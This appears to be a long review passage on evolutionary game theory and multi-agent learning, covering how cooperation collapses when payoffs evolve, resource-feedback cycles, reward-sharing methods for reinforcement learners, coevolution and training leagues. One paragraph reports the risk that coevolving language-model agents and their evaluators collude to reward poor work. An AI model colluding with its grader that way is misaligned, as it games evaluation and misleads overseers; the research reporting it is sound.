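Stewart and Plotkin (2014), in *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games*, found that cooperation can decline even as it becomes more rewarding. They let both strategies and payoffs mutate in an endlessly repeated donation game, where cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by C and raises the partner's by B.

They assumed that B and C rise and fall together, with B = γC + k. Their 100 players started with B = 3 and C = 1, and in the main simulations γ was 1.25, so k was 1.75. Only strategies evolved until the population cooperated. After that, half of all mutations changed a player's own payoffs, moving B by at most 0.1.

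Suppose a mutation raises a player's B by 0.1 and C by 0.08. Among cooperators, this player earns 0.02 more per round than the others, so the mutation tends to spread. Over many such steps, the reward for mutual cooperation, B − C, keeps growing.

As the benefit B and cost C of cooperation rise, the payoff from exploiting a forgiving partner grows faster than the payoff from mutual cooperation. In a population of generous tit-for-tat players who forgive a third of defections, the players earn B − C from each other, and a defector among them earns B/3. At the start, the cooperators earn 2 and the defector earns 1. When C reaches 7 and B reaches 10.5, both earn 3.5, and any further increase favours the defector.

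Across 100,000 simulated populations, defectors soon replaced cooperators as the most common type. The average payoff often fell even though the payoff for mutual cooperation was higher than ever.

### Why fewer cooperative strategies hold up

To explain the collapse, Stewart and Plotkin worked out which memory-one strategies are "robust", meaning that selection favours no mutant over them, though equally good mutants can still spread by chance.

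They describe a strategy by four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome of the previous round. In p_cd, for example, the player cooperated and the partner defected. Strategies that cooperate with themselves have p_cc = 1. They are robust if

p_dc < (B/C)(1 − p_cd) and p_dd < (B/C − 1)(1 − p_cd).

Strategies that defect against themselves have p_dd = 0, and are robust if

p_cc < 1 − (B/C − 1)p_dc and p_cd < 1 − (B/C)p_dc.

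Only the ratio B/C matters in these conditions. Each type leaves three probabilities free, so its strategies fill a cube, and the volume of the robust region gives the share of them that are robust. With γ = 1.25, the conditions give these shares:

| C | B | B − C | B/C | Robust share of self-cooperating strategies | Robust share of self-defecting strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 71% | 13% |
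| 2 | 4.25 | 2.25 | 2.13 | 51% | 19% |
| 5 | 8 | 3 | 1.6 | 26% | 27% |
| 20 | 26.75 | 6.75 | 1.34 | 14% | 34% |

A random mutant is therefore less and less likely to be a cooperative strategy that lasts. The time a population spends with each type of strategy also depends on how easily other strategies displace that type. An approximation that combines both factors closely matched the simulations.

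### The condition on returns

The collapse requires γ to be above 1, meaning that each extra unit of cost brings more than one extra unit of benefit. Otherwise selection would not push costs up. When Stewart and Plotkin set γ to 0.75 and started from a defecting population with B = 6 and C = 5, selection lowered both payoffs and cooperators took over. Cooperation also remained stable when B could rise while C stayed fixed.

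The formula also requires k to be positive, because B/C equals γ + k/C, which falls as C grows only if k is above zero. All the collapses in these simulations began with a ratio of 3 and a γ of at most 2, which makes k positive. Cooperation is therefore in danger when further investment still adds benefit, but less per unit than earlier investment did. Such diminishing returns are common, so the result is more worrying than if it applied only to a special case.

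It also matters whose payoffs a mutation changes. If players set the benefit that their partners receive, they can lower their own costs by giving less. B and C then fall, and the population cooperates more but gains less from it, so a high cooperation rate would be misleading.

The collapse persisted under weak selection, when mutant strategies resembled their parents, and when payoff mutations were a thousand times rarer than strategy mutations. Longer memories might still prevent it. Nowak reports that strategies with a memory of two rounds can resolve games with payoffs as extreme as a prisoner's dilemma with T = 41, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −40, which corresponds to a B/C of only 1.025. However, Nowak kept the payoffs fixed and so did not test whether cooperation survives while they change.

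Stewart and Plotkin also let α, the fraction of the lost benefit that an exploited cooperator recovers, evolve. After the collapse, α rose to its maximum and most players came to alternate between cooperating and defecting. Two players who take turns then average B − C/2, more than the B − C they would earn by always cooperating. Their average payoff has therefore recovered, although they cooperate only 50% of the time.

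### When strategies use up a shared resource

In Stewart and Plotkin's model, payoffs change because players inherit different ones. They can also change because of what the population does to its surroundings. Weitz, Eksin and colleagues (2016), in *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback*, modelled a resource that defectors deplete and cooperators restore. If x is the share of cooperators and n is the state of the resource, from 0 (depleted) to 1 (full), then

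ε · dx/dt = x(1 − x)(π_C − π_D)

dn/dt = n(1 − n)[θx − (1 − x)].

Here π_C and π_D are the payoffs of cooperators and defectors, and both payoffs depend on x and n. θ is how fast cooperators restore the resource relative to how fast defectors degrade it. A small ε means strategies change much faster than the resource does.

In the simplest version, players face a prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 when the resource is full, and depletion swaps the payoffs for cooperating and defecting. Cooperators therefore spread whenever the resource level n is below one half. With θ = 2, the resource recovers whenever cooperators make up more than a third of the population.

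A population of defectors depletes the resource until cooperation has the higher payoff. Cooperators then spread and restore the resource, which gives defection the higher payoff again. The population follows a closed loop that depends on its starting point, as in the voluntary public goods game.

The average share of cooperators is the same on every loop. The resource ends each loop where it began, so θx − (1 − x) must average zero, and the average of x is therefore 1/(1 + θ), or a third when θ = 2. If cooperators become twice as good at restoring the resource, the average drops to a fifth, because fewer of them are needed to offset the defectors.

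### When the cycle dies out

Swapping the payoffs is mathematically convenient but odd, since mutual cooperation then pays more when the resource is depleted. Weitz and colleagues therefore analysed more general payoffs, with the subscript 1 for a full resource and 0 for a depleted one. They kept the assumption that defection is always better when the resource is full and cooperation is always better when it is depleted. Oscillations then persist if

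(P₁ − S₁)(R₀ − T₀) > (S₀ − P₀)(T₁ − R₁).

Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay (2020), in *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks*, interpret these differences as incentives to lead or follow a change in behavior. When the resource is plentiful, T₁ − R₁ is the incentive to lead a gold rush by being the first to exploit it, and P₁ − S₁ is the incentive to follow once everyone else has. When the resource is poor, S₀ − P₀ is the incentive to lead an environmental movement, and R₀ − T₀ is the incentive to follow one. The population keeps cycling if the incentives to follow outweigh the incentives to lead, because each swing then overshoots.

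Two examples from Weitz and colleagues fall on either side of the line:

| | Keeps cycling | Settles |
|---|---|---|
| Lead a gold rush (T₁ − R₁) | 0.5 | 3 |
| Follow a gold rush (P₁ − S₁) | 0.25 | 1 |
| Lead an environmental movement (S₀ − P₀) | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| Follow an environmental movement (R₀ − T₀) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Product of the incentives to follow | 0.375 | 1.5 |
| Product of the incentives to lead | 0.125 | 2.85 |

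In the first example, the swings widen and the population spends longer and longer near each extreme, including universal defection with a depleted resource. In a finite population, one of these collapses could end cooperation permanently.

The second example avoids those collapses, but some waste remains. With θ = 2, it settles with one third of the population cooperating and the resource at about 40% of its range. Everyone earns about 1.9, compared with 4 if they all cooperated and the resource were full.

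If cooperating is no better than defecting when others defect in a depleted environment, nobody has a reason to start the recovery, so the resource stays depleted. Weitz and colleagues conclude that rewarding cooperators in that situation is necessary to avert the tragedy of the commons, though not always sufficient.

### How fast the resource responds

In the model of Weitz and colleagues, how fast the resource changes relative to the strategies does not affect whether the population cycles. Tilman and colleagues found that this is a special case. In their model, resources can regrow on their own, like a fish stock, or decay, like a pollutant. Cycles then also require the environment to respond slowly enough. If it responds quickly, the incentive to switch strategies disappears before too many players have switched.

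In one of their examples, the incentives to lead and follow a gold rush are 2 and 1, and those to lead and follow an environmental movement are 1 and 3. The incentives to follow are stronger, since their product is 3 and the product of the incentives to lead is 2. But linearising the equations around the mixed equilibrium shows that the cycle appears only if the environment changes at less than about 0.065 times the speed of the strategies. *Coevolutionary game dynamics with localized environmental resource feedback* (2024) describes a similar transition when the resource varies from place to place, with fast enough updating turning oscillations into an equilibrium.

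The simplest model of harvesting a common resource never cycles. A harvester's profit depends on the stock and their own effort, and other people's choices affect it only through the stock. The incentives to lead and follow are therefore equal, and the population settles on a stable mix of high and low effort. The population can cycle if harvesters become more efficient as more people use the same method, because that strengthens the incentive to follow.

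Slow feedback can also end a cycle and lead the population to restraint. Tilman and colleagues studied a case in which nobody in a population of low-impact users gains by switching to high-impact use, so that population is stable. When the environment responded at intermediate speeds, the population could either reach that state or keep cycling, depending on where it started. When the environment responded more slowly, the cycle disappeared and every starting point led to low-impact use.

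A designer can also change the game on purpose. *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of bimatrix games* shows that a suitable rule for switching between two sets of payoffs can keep cooperators and defectors oscillating, even though they could not coexist stably under either set alone. This keeps cooperation from disappearing, though it still collapses repeatedly.

### Reinforcement learners under changing rewards

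Reinforcement learning agents adjust their behaviour to increase their rewards, and in social dilemmas this often leads them to defect. One remedy is to let them reward or penalise each other, but an incentive of fixed size may become too weak when the other rewards grow.

In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) propose DRIVE, a method in which agents exchange differences in reward. An agent that does at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own recent average reward minus the reported one, and both sides adjust the rewards they learn from.

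Their prisoner's dilemma has T = 0, R = −1, P = −2 and S = −3. If one agent keeps defecting against a cooperator, the cooperator's reply is −3 − 0 = −3. The defector's reward falls from 0 to −3 and the cooperator's rises from −3 to 0. Cooperating is now better whatever the other agent does. Multiplying every reward by five also multiplies the reply by five, so the adjustment still works.

Fixed incentives lack this property. In MATE, one of the comparison methods, agents exchange tokens of a fixed value, which must be at least the larger of P − S and (T − R)/3. With these payoffs the minimum is 1, the value used in the experiments, so any increase in the scale of the rewards makes the token too small.

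Altmann and colleagues tested DRIVE in four environments:

- a prisoner's dilemma repeated for 150 rounds;
- Coin, with either two or four agents, where any coin earns the collector 1 but taking one of another agent's colour costs that agent 2; and
- Harvest, where 12 agents pick apples that grow back more slowly when few others are nearby, and can temporarily disable each other.

They compared it with MATE, agents that learn what incentives to give (LIO), agents that dislike unequal rewards, and naive learners that receive no such incentives. For the two-agent games, they also used published results for two methods that anticipate how the other agent will learn. Apart from those two, they ran each method 20 times, for 4,000 training epochs of ten episodes each.

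With stable rewards, DRIVE and MATE were the most cooperative methods in Coin and Harvest. The experimenters then changed the rewards during training, using four schedules. The rewards grew steadily to five times their original size in one, shrank to about 2% of it in another, rose in steps from ten times the original in a third, and oscillated while fading in the fourth.

The first three schedules had no significant effect on DRIVE's learning curves. MATE maintained its performance only in Harvest with steadily growing rewards, and in some other cases it became less cooperative than the naive learners. LIO maintained its performance in four-agent Coin but deteriorated elsewhere.

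The oscillating schedule comes closest to testing recovery. It briefly reduces the differences between rewards to almost nothing, around epochs 785, 2,356 and 3,927. Cooperation under DRIVE dipped at such points and quickly returned, while cooperation under MATE did not recover.

These schedules changed the size of the rewards but not the dilemma itself. In Stewart and Plotkin's terms, the prisoner's dilemma here has a B/C of 2, and multiplying all rewards by five leaves that ratio unchanged. The experiment therefore shows that DRIVE can handle rescaled rewards, but it did not test the kind of change that destroyed cooperation in the evolving game.

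DRIVE also depends on partners following the protocol. Altmann and colleagues argue that an agent gains no stable advantage by withholding its reports, because it loses the benefits of the exchange. But their analysis of the two-agent case shows that a defector that sends no report keeps the full temptation payoff. False replies can also penalise innocent agents. Good performance among agents that all use DRIVE is therefore weak evidence of how well it would work with unfamiliar partners.

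A changing reward can cause problems even when agents have no conflict of interest. Keddouri (*Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) studied cooperative agents whose rewards a language model adjusts during training, and concluded that the reward signal needs to stay stationary.

### Tasks generated as agents improve

Open-ended learning also changes the task itself. An early example, POET (2019), generated obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers. It kept new courses that were neither too easy nor too hard, and tried walkers from one course on another. Success meant getting through difficult terrain, and each walker was alone, so the experiment offered no opportunity to cooperate or defect.

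DeepMind's XLand (2021) generated three-dimensional worlds and games, many with several players whose goals could match or conflict. The main measure was how well agents scored on games they had not seen in training. The developers also reported some cooperation in hand-written games. In a version of Chicken, where each player wants the other to give way, an agent cooperated more with a copy of itself as training went on. Because a copy plays the same way, this is little evidence of how the agent would treat an unfamiliar agent.

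More recent work lets agents revise what they find rewarding. Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, placed simulated creatures in a simple ecosystem and changed the conditions they needed to survive. The creatures gave up a behaviour that was rewarding at first but later harmful, and responded appropriately to new objects. These results concern adaptation and survival, not whether the creatures would exploit each other given the chance.

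Measuring general competence is a poor way to test cooperation. In a prisoner's dilemma, an agent that exploits cooperative partners would score higher than one that cooperates with them if the benchmark adds up individual scores. To find out whether varied tasks make cooperation robust, experimenters would have to include social dilemmas among the unseen games and report what both players earned, preferably pairing agents that were trained separately.

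*Emergent Cooperation Under Uncertain Incentive Alignment* comes closer to such a test. Its agents trained in games that ranged from fully competitive to fully cooperative, and they were unsure how well their interests matched those of the others. This uncertainty substantially reduced their ability to cooperate. Variety in the games can therefore weaken cooperation if agents cannot tell which game they are playing.

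## Coevolving opponents and training leagues in competitive games

Opponents that learn can also give an agent new tasks that nobody had to design. Since around 1990, engineers have evolved programs against each other in the hope that each side's progress would force the other to improve, a method known as competitive coevolution. They have learned a great deal about how to keep a population from settling, but mostly in contests where one side's gain is the other's loss.

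### Sorting networks and their parasites

In an influential early case from outside games, *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, Hillis (1990) evolved sorting networks, which sort a list through a fixed sequence of comparisons, swapping any two compared elements that are in the wrong order. Hillis wanted a network that could sort any list of 16 elements in as few comparisons as possible. Human designers had reduced the number from 65 in 1962 to 60 in 1969.

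Hillis placed 65,536 sorting networks on a grid, scored each by the share of test lists it sorted correctly, and let the better half breed with their neighbours. The best network needed 65 comparisons. Populations tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations. By then, nearly every network passed most of the tests, so the scores were little help in telling which networks were better.

Hillis then added a second population of "parasites". Each parasite was a set of 10 to 20 test lists, and it scored a point for every list that the network at its grid position failed to sort. Whenever many networks shared a flaw, tests that exposed it spread, and those networks became less common. The populations were still changing after tens of thousands of generations. The best network needed only 61 comparisons.

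Hillis also tried changing the tests over time or across the grid without evolving them, but did not describe the results. The experiment therefore supports changing the tests, but is weaker evidence that they need to evolve.

### Telling progress from going in circles

Progress in sorting networks is easy to measure by counting the comparisons and checking whether the network works. Most games have no such measure. Two populations' win rates against each other stay the same whether both improve equally fast, cycle through the same strategies, or get worse together.

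In 1995, Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed testing whether coevolving populations are progressing or cycling by pitting the current champion against the opposing champions of all earlier generations. If the populations have progressed steadily, the current champion beats every earlier opponent. If they have been cycling, it beats some and loses to others, just as a paper player would beat opponents from a rock phase and lose to those from a scissors phase.

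*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (Nolfi and Pagliuca, 2025) distinguishes between local progress, which is improvement against current opponents, historical progress, which is improvement against past ones, and global progress, which is improvement against all possible opponents. Experimenters can estimate global progress by testing agents against opponents from separate evolutionary runs, which is the competitive version of testing cooperative agents with unfamiliar partners.

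A population can improve against its past opponents (historical progress) without improving against opponents in general (global progress). In one set of experiments, individuals that had evolved against an archive of past opponents lost to individuals that had evolved without one.

### Cycling, disengagement and mediocrity

Early experiments with competing robots usually began with real progress, but then the robots cycled endlessly, abandoning old strategies and later rediscovering them. Simione and Nolfi wrote in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019) that no such experiment had yet shown long-term global progress. According to *Substitution of the Fittest* (2021), cycling is more likely in games with a rock-paper-scissors structure.

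Competition can also stop being useful because one side becomes too strong, a problem that Shi and colleagues call detachment and other researchers call disengagement. This is more likely when the task favours one side. In their experiments with predator and prey robots, Nolfi and Pagliuca made the predators slower than the prey so that neither side would always win.

One remedy is to stop rewarding opponents for being as harmful as possible. *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002) tested less virulent parasites in a simple model and on sorting networks, with promising results. But rewarding opponents for being informative can favor the wrong ones. *Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution* (2014) describes an unsuccessful attempt to reward individuals against which opponents' scores varied widely. Such individuals tended not to be very challenging.

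Two populations can also settle into what Ficici and Pollack (1998), in *Challenges in Coevolutionary Learning*, call a "mediocre stable state". The populations keep returning to the same few strategies, so they appear to compete but don't improve. Sklar, Blair and Pollack (1998), in *Co-evolutionary Learning*, point to collusion as one cause. For example, if a tutor and a student both earn credit for correct answers, both benefit from easy questions.

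Recent systems in which language-model agents evolve together with their evaluators face a similar risk, that agent and evaluator will reward each other for poor work. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues evolved a code reviewer alongside the agent that wrote the code. The coding agent passed 82.1% of unseen tasks, compared with 75.0% when the evaluator stayed fixed. In other tasks, they tied graders to human marks on mathematical olympiad problems and added an objective that favoured reviewers that were equally strict with AI-written and human-written papers. These outside standards make it harder for agent and evaluator to drift into rewarding poor work.

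In all these systems, cooperation between the two sides would be a fault. A parasite that didn't challenge its network, for example, would serve no purpose.

### Rock-paper-scissors against the whole past

Suppose a designer trains each new rock-paper-scissors agent to beat the previous one. If the first agent plays rock, the second plays paper, the third plays scissors and the fourth plays rock again. The cycle repeats forever, and no agent is better than the one three steps earlier.

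George Brown proposed an alternative in 1951, called fictitious play, in which each new player makes the best reply to the average of all past play. Suppose again that the first agent plays rock, and that an agent keeps its predecessor's move if two moves are equally good. The next three agents play paper, the six after that play scissors, the next nine play rock, the next twelve play paper, and so on. The moves still rotate, but ever more slowly, and their overall shares approach one third each:

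| Agents so far | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 21.7% | 32.6% | 45.7% |
| 631 | 30.1% | 33.3% | 36.6% |
| 60,301 | 33.0% | 33.3% | 33.7% |

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses each move one third of the time is at the Nash equilibrium and cannot lose on average to anyone. In every two-player zero-sum game, where the two payoffs always add up to zero, the averages produced by fictitious play approach an equilibrium, but the individual agents may not. Agent 60,301 still plays scissors every time and would lose every game against rock. To benefit from the average, the designer has to use the whole collection of agents or train one agent to imitate their mixture.

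### From the hall of fame to policy-space response oracles

In 1997, Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew introduced the hall of fame, a practical way to train against past opponents. The algorithm saves the best individual of each generation and tests new individuals against randomly chosen members of this archive. As the archive grows, more and more of the tests are against weak or redundant opponents, so later algorithms prune it. *Substitution of the Fittest* describes one such algorithm, which keeps only unique members that no other member outperforms.

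Nolfi and Pagliuca compared a basic archive with three alternatives in their predator and prey task. The first pruned the archive, and the second filled a shared archive from ten separately evolving populations. The third used no archive and instead evaluated new candidates on a full set of 80 opponents, including some they had not met in recent generations, and kept those that did better than existing members. All four methods eventually produced global progress, but the one without an archive did best. Protecting agents from overfitting to their recent opponents may therefore matter more than preserving past opponents.

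Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, choose the mixture of opponents more carefully. The algorithm calculates an equilibrium among the strategies found so far, trains a best reply to that mixture, adds it to the collection and repeats. In rock-paper-scissors, if it starts with rock, the best reply is paper. Between rock and paper, the equilibrium is always to play paper, so the next reply is scissors. With all three moves available, the equilibrium is to play each one third of the time, so the search ends after two additions.

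These differences matter more in larger games. Shi and colleagues tested versions of rock-paper-scissors with up to 1,000 moves. With three moves, fictitious play came closest to equilibrium among the methods that learned from past strategies, but it failed to converge with 100. PSRO came closest with 1,000 moves, but it needed much more computation.

### The AlphaStar league

The strategy video game StarCraft II has far too many strategies to list, and many of them counter each other. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which Oriol Vinyals and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2019, reached a level above 99.8% of ranked human players. Its agents first learned to imitate human games and then trained in a league with three types of agent:

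- Main agents had to do well against everyone, and were the ones that DeepMind intended to use.
- Main exploiters trained only to find weaknesses in the main agents.
- League exploiters looked for strategies that beat the league as a whole.

The league regularly saved frozen copies of all its agents as future opponents. The exploiters did not have to be good players in general, and the system periodically reset them to their starting point so that they would find new weaknesses.

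Main agents played 35% of their games against current main agents, 50% against past members of the league, and 15% against past main exploiters and past main agents that they could no longer beat. When choosing past opponents, the league favoured those that an agent was less likely to beat. One such rule weights each opponent by (1 − w)², where w is the agent's chance of beating it. If an agent beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, the rule assigns about 1% of its games to the first, 28% to the second and 71% to the third.

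The developers tested parts of this design in smaller experiments on one map with one of the game's three races. Adding exploiters made the main agents stronger and the league as a whole harder to exploit. Agents trained only against current versions of themselves also earned high ratings but lost more often to their own past versions, so an agent in a game like this can have a high rating even though it has forgotten how to beat earlier opponents.

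### Digital Red Queen

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to study a simpler arms race. The setting is Core War, a 1984 programming game in which small programs called warriors share the memory of a simulated computer. Code and data are stored together, so a warrior can overwrite another's instructions and make it crash. The last warrior running wins.

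Each run starts with one warrior. In every round, the algorithm evolves a new warrior to do well in a battle with its predecessors, which no longer change. The language model, GPT-4.1 mini, writes new programs and modifies existing ones. To preserve variety during a round, the algorithm groups programs by how many parallel processes they start and how much memory they use, and keeps the best program in each group. When Kumar and colleagues removed this grouping, the results were significantly worse.

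They first ran a single round against a fixed opponent, once for each of 294 human-written warriors. For 96.3% of the human warriors, at least one of the resulting programs won or tied. But a single program defeated or tied with only 27.9% of them on average, because most programs were specialized to one opponent.

Kumar and colleagues then ran the full procedure from 96 different starting warriors and tested the resulting warriors against 317 human-written ones that they had not trained against. The share of these opponents that a warrior defeated or tied with rose over the rounds. One of the better warriors defeated 80% and tied with another 4%.

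Warriors from separate runs also became more alike in how well they did against each human opponent, although their code remained just as varied. Within each run, behaviour changed less and less from round to round. This slowdown is partly expected, because each new opponent makes less difference as the number of old ones grows. The convergence between separate runs is more surprising, and suggests that one general style of play works well against many opponents. The trend was weak, though, and Kumar and colleagues could detect it only by combining many runs.

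Increasing the number of previous champions each new warrior had to face from one to ten reduced rock-paper-scissors cycles by 77%. Yet warriors became better against unseen opponents even when they faced only the latest champion. All versions could reuse code from earlier champions, so even those warriors had some information from earlier rounds.

In Digital Red Queen, the warriors became more robust while their behaviour slowly converged, so the paper is not evidence that endless change makes agents robust. The changing opponents seem to have helped by exposing weaknesses.

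### Damping the cycles

An archive does not always stop the current population from cycling. Shi and colleagues added a hall of fame to an evolutionary algorithm for rock-paper-scissors, and the population still cycled. This fits the earlier calculation, in which the average of all past play settled but the latest agents did not.

Their own remedy, the marker gene method, uses the reference individual described earlier. At first, 90% of an individual's score comes from its result against this reference and 10% from its results against a sample of current opponents. If it does well against the reference but poorly against the sample, the sample results count for more, up to half of the score. This discourages individuals from specialising in beating the reference.

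The algorithm replaces the reference only after at least a quarter of the population has scored above a threshold for five generations in a row, and the new reference must itself have survived at least five generations. Once the population had settled near one third for each move, the reference kept changing slightly, so individuals still faced some variety. Shi and colleagues support the method with a stability analysis that covers only strictly competitive games.

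Benford and Lehre derive conditions under which a coevolutionary algorithm reliably keeps a Nash equilibrium after finding it. This guarantee is valuable in a zero-sum game, but in a social dilemma it could preserve universal defection.

### Why an average over history is not a norm

In a zero-sum game, a robust strategy is one that is hard to exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, playing each move at random one third of the time guarantees an average score of at least zero, whatever the opponent does. Core War is similar because its scoring rule divides a fixed number of points among the warriors, so they cannot all gain by working together.

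The same standard leads to defection in the donation game. An ALLD player never earns less than zero or less than its partner. A TFT player can lose the cost of one cooperative move to a defector, but it earns far more with another reciprocator. Training agents to be as hard to exploit as possible would therefore remove their willingness to take the first risk that cooperation requires.

Averaging over history also has a different effect in the donation game than in rock-paper-scissors, where it produces the best available way to play. Suppose a population in the earlier donation game, with a benefit of 3, a cost of 1 and ten rounds on average, spends half its time playing TFT and half playing ALLD. An agent that imitated this history by choosing one of the two strategies at random before each game would be an unreliable partner. Two such agents would earn an average of 5.5 each, compared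 with 20 for two TFT players. The mixture is not an equilibrium either, since TFT earns 9.5 against it and ALLD earns 1.5.

What an agent learns from an archive in this game depends on which strategies are in it. The table shows what a new agent can expect to earn against three archives:

| Contents of the archive | ALLC earns | ALLD earns | TFT earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half ALLC, half ALLD | 5 | 15 | 9.5 |
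| Half ALLD, half TFT | 5 | 1.5 | 9.5 |
| One third each | 10 | 11 | 13 |

An archive of unconditional cooperators (ALLC) and unconditional defectors (ALLD) favours defection, because the cooperators are easy to exploit and the defectors always defect. If the rest of the archive is split equally between ALLC and ALLD, tit-for-tat (TFT) players have to make up about 24% of the archive before TFT becomes the best reply. Varied co-players therefore don't help cooperation unless enough of them reciprocate.

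Once there are enough reciprocators, however, an archive could prevent the shift from TFT to ALLC that undermines cooperation in evolving populations. This shift normally happens because retaliation is useless when nobody defects. If a share d of the archive's members are defectors, TFT earns 9d more than ALLC, so agents have a reason to keep retaliating. Frequent mutation had the same effect in Tkadlec and colleagues' model. TFT's advantage shrinks if the archive keeps growing and old defectors become a smaller share of it, unless the designer continues to sample them often.

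PSRO can also fail by stopping at mutual defection. If it starts with ALLC, the best reply is ALLD, which is then the equilibrium between the two. No strategy earns more than zero against ALLD, so the search can stop there. TFT would earn −1 against ALLD, and the algorithm never pairs two TFT players, who would earn 20 each. A search that starts with TFT could remain cooperative, because no strategy can expect to earn more than 20 against it. Players cannot save a defection for the last round, since the game may end after any round.

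These arguments rest on simple payoff tables. Experiments by Shi and colleagues provide a partial test, since they used the same algorithms in rock-paper-scissors and Stag Hunt. In their Stag Hunt, two players earn 5 each if both hunt stag and 2 each if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the stag hunter earns nothing and the hare hunter earns 3. Mutual stag hunting is an equilibrium, so the players need only trust each other to reach it.

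In 30 runs, fictitious play ended with a 47% chance of hunting stag and PSRO with 23%. The spread of the results suggests that each run ended almost entirely at one equilibrium or the other. An evolutionary algorithm without an archive or a reference opponent hunted stag in all 30 runs, although it had failed to settle in rock-paper-scissors.

The payoffs explain why fictitious play did no better than a coin toss. Hunting stag is the best reply only if the other player has hunted stag more than half the time. A little early bad luck therefore makes hare the best reply, and each hare hunt after that lowers the share of stag hunts further.

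Training against history did not always discourage cooperation. Shi and colleagues also tested a game with a shared resource that could be rich, poor or collapsed. Each state on its own was a prisoner's dilemma, but mutual defection could make the resource worse and mutual cooperation could restore it. Fictitious play produced the most cooperation of any method when the resource was poor or collapsed. When it was rich, agents trained with several other methods cooperated only about half the time or less. Agents trained with the marker gene method cooperated 95% of the time in the rich state, 98% in the poor one and 92% in the collapsed one.

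Shi and colleagues did not report how these agents fared with partners from outside their training, but the rules of the game suggest they would be easy to exploit. A rich resource deteriorates only if both players defect, so one player can defect constantly while the other keeps the resource rich by cooperating. Two trained agents playing together would earn about 3.8 each per round. A partner that defected whenever the resource was rich, and cooperated otherwise, would earn about 4.6 and leave the trained agent with about 0.2. The trained agent could not retaliate, because its choices depended only on the state of the resource.

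## Selfish learners with unequal learning rates

A training league varies an agent's opponents, but agents in a population can also differ in how fast they learn. In one recent model, this difference alone determined whether selfish agents ended up cooperating or defecting.

### The model

In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) simulated 2,500 agents in an endlessly repeated donation game with b = 1 and c = 0.5. The agents use reactive strategies (p, q), as in Tkadlec and colleagues' model of frequent mutation. An agent cooperates with probability p (reciprocity) after its partner cooperates, and with probability q (forgiveness) after its partner defects. Both probabilities stay between 0.001 and 0.999, which amounts to a small rate of mistakes.

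The agents start with random strategies. At each step, every agent plays everyone, works out which small change in p and q would raise its average payoff fastest, and moves in that direction. Its learning rate sets how far it moves. The agents never copy each other, change at random or anticipate how others will learn.

In one version, every agent had a learning rate of 0.2. In the other, the rates were spread evenly between 0.01 and 0.39, so the average was the same. With equal rates, the whole population ended up at ALLD and earned almost nothing. With unequal rates, it approached a form of GTFT that forgives about half of all defections. Agents in a population playing that strategy earn about 0.499 per round, almost as much as they would if everyone cooperated unconditionally.

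### When it pays to cooperate more

Let r = p − q be an agent's responsiveness, meaning how much more likely it is to cooperate after cooperation than after defection. If agent 1 cooperates in a share x₁ of rounds, its partner cooperates in a share q₂ + r₂x₁. Agent 1 gains b for each of the partner's cooperative moves and pays c for each of its own, so its payoff per round is

bq₂ + (br₂ − c)x₁.

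Cooperating more therefore raises an agent's payoff only if br₂ − c is positive, so the partner's responsiveness must exceed c/b, which is 0.5 here. The agent's own strategy does not affect this condition.

| Partner | Responsiveness | Gain from always cooperating instead of never |
|---|---|---|
| TFT | 1 | 0.5 |
| GTFT that forgives 30% | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| GTFT that forgives 50% | 0.5 | 0 |
| ALLC or ALLD | 0 | −0.5 |

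Unconditional cooperators give a selfish learner as much reason to defect as unconditional defectors do.

### How slow learners rescue cooperation

The average responsiveness of a random population is zero, so at first every agent gains by cooperating less. Reciprocity and forgiveness both fall, and the fast learners soon become defectors.

Once most agents defect, a slow learner seldom has to respond to cooperation, so its reciprocity hardly affects its payoff, but its forgiveness greatly reduces that payoff. In a population of pure defectors, forgiveness falls 999 times as fast as reciprocity. An agent with a learning rate of 0.01 and a forgiveness of 0.5 would become fully unforgiving in about 100 steps and lose only about 0.0005 of its reciprocity. Some slow learners therefore reach minimum forgiveness with almost all their reciprocity left.

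With equal rates, both traits drop together across all the agents, and none of them keeps such a high reciprocity. When forgiveness ran out, the equal-rate population had higher average reciprocity than the mixed population, but its most reciprocal agents were less reciprocal than the mixed population's, and this mattered more than the average.

The payoffs explain why. When nobody forgives, a partner with responsiveness s pushes an agent with responsiveness t towards more reciprocity in proportion to

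(bs − c)(1 + s)/(1 − st)².

If both have a responsiveness of 0.95, this comes to about 92, while a defector contributes −0.5. One such partner outweighs about 185 defectors, compared with fewer than three if both have a responsiveness of 0.7. Two highly reciprocal agents cooperate with each other for long spells, and a little more reciprocity makes those spells much longer.

Wolfe and Plotkin tested when unequal learning rates matter by switching the rates once forgiveness had run out. The mixed population still reached GTFT when every agent had the same low rate after the switch, and the equal-rate population still ended at ALLD when its agents were given unequal rates. Unequal rates therefore matter during the initial collapse, when they preserve a few reciprocal agents.

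These agents then become even more reciprocal and approach TFT. Because they mostly gain from partners that respond strongly, they also start to forgive, and the defectors follow later. By step 5,800, every agent had maximum reciprocity, and average forgiveness was 0.41.

When average forgiveness approached 0.5, several of the most forgiving agents began to exploit the others by reciprocating less. Most of the population responded by forgiving less, and all but one of the exploiters went back to reciprocating. To see what would happen much later, Wolfe and Plotkin took 125 representative agents from the end of the simulation, multiplied their learning rates by 100 and ran another ten billion steps. The last exploiter also went back to reciprocating, and the agents kept moving closer to GTFT without quite reaching it.

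### What the theorems prove

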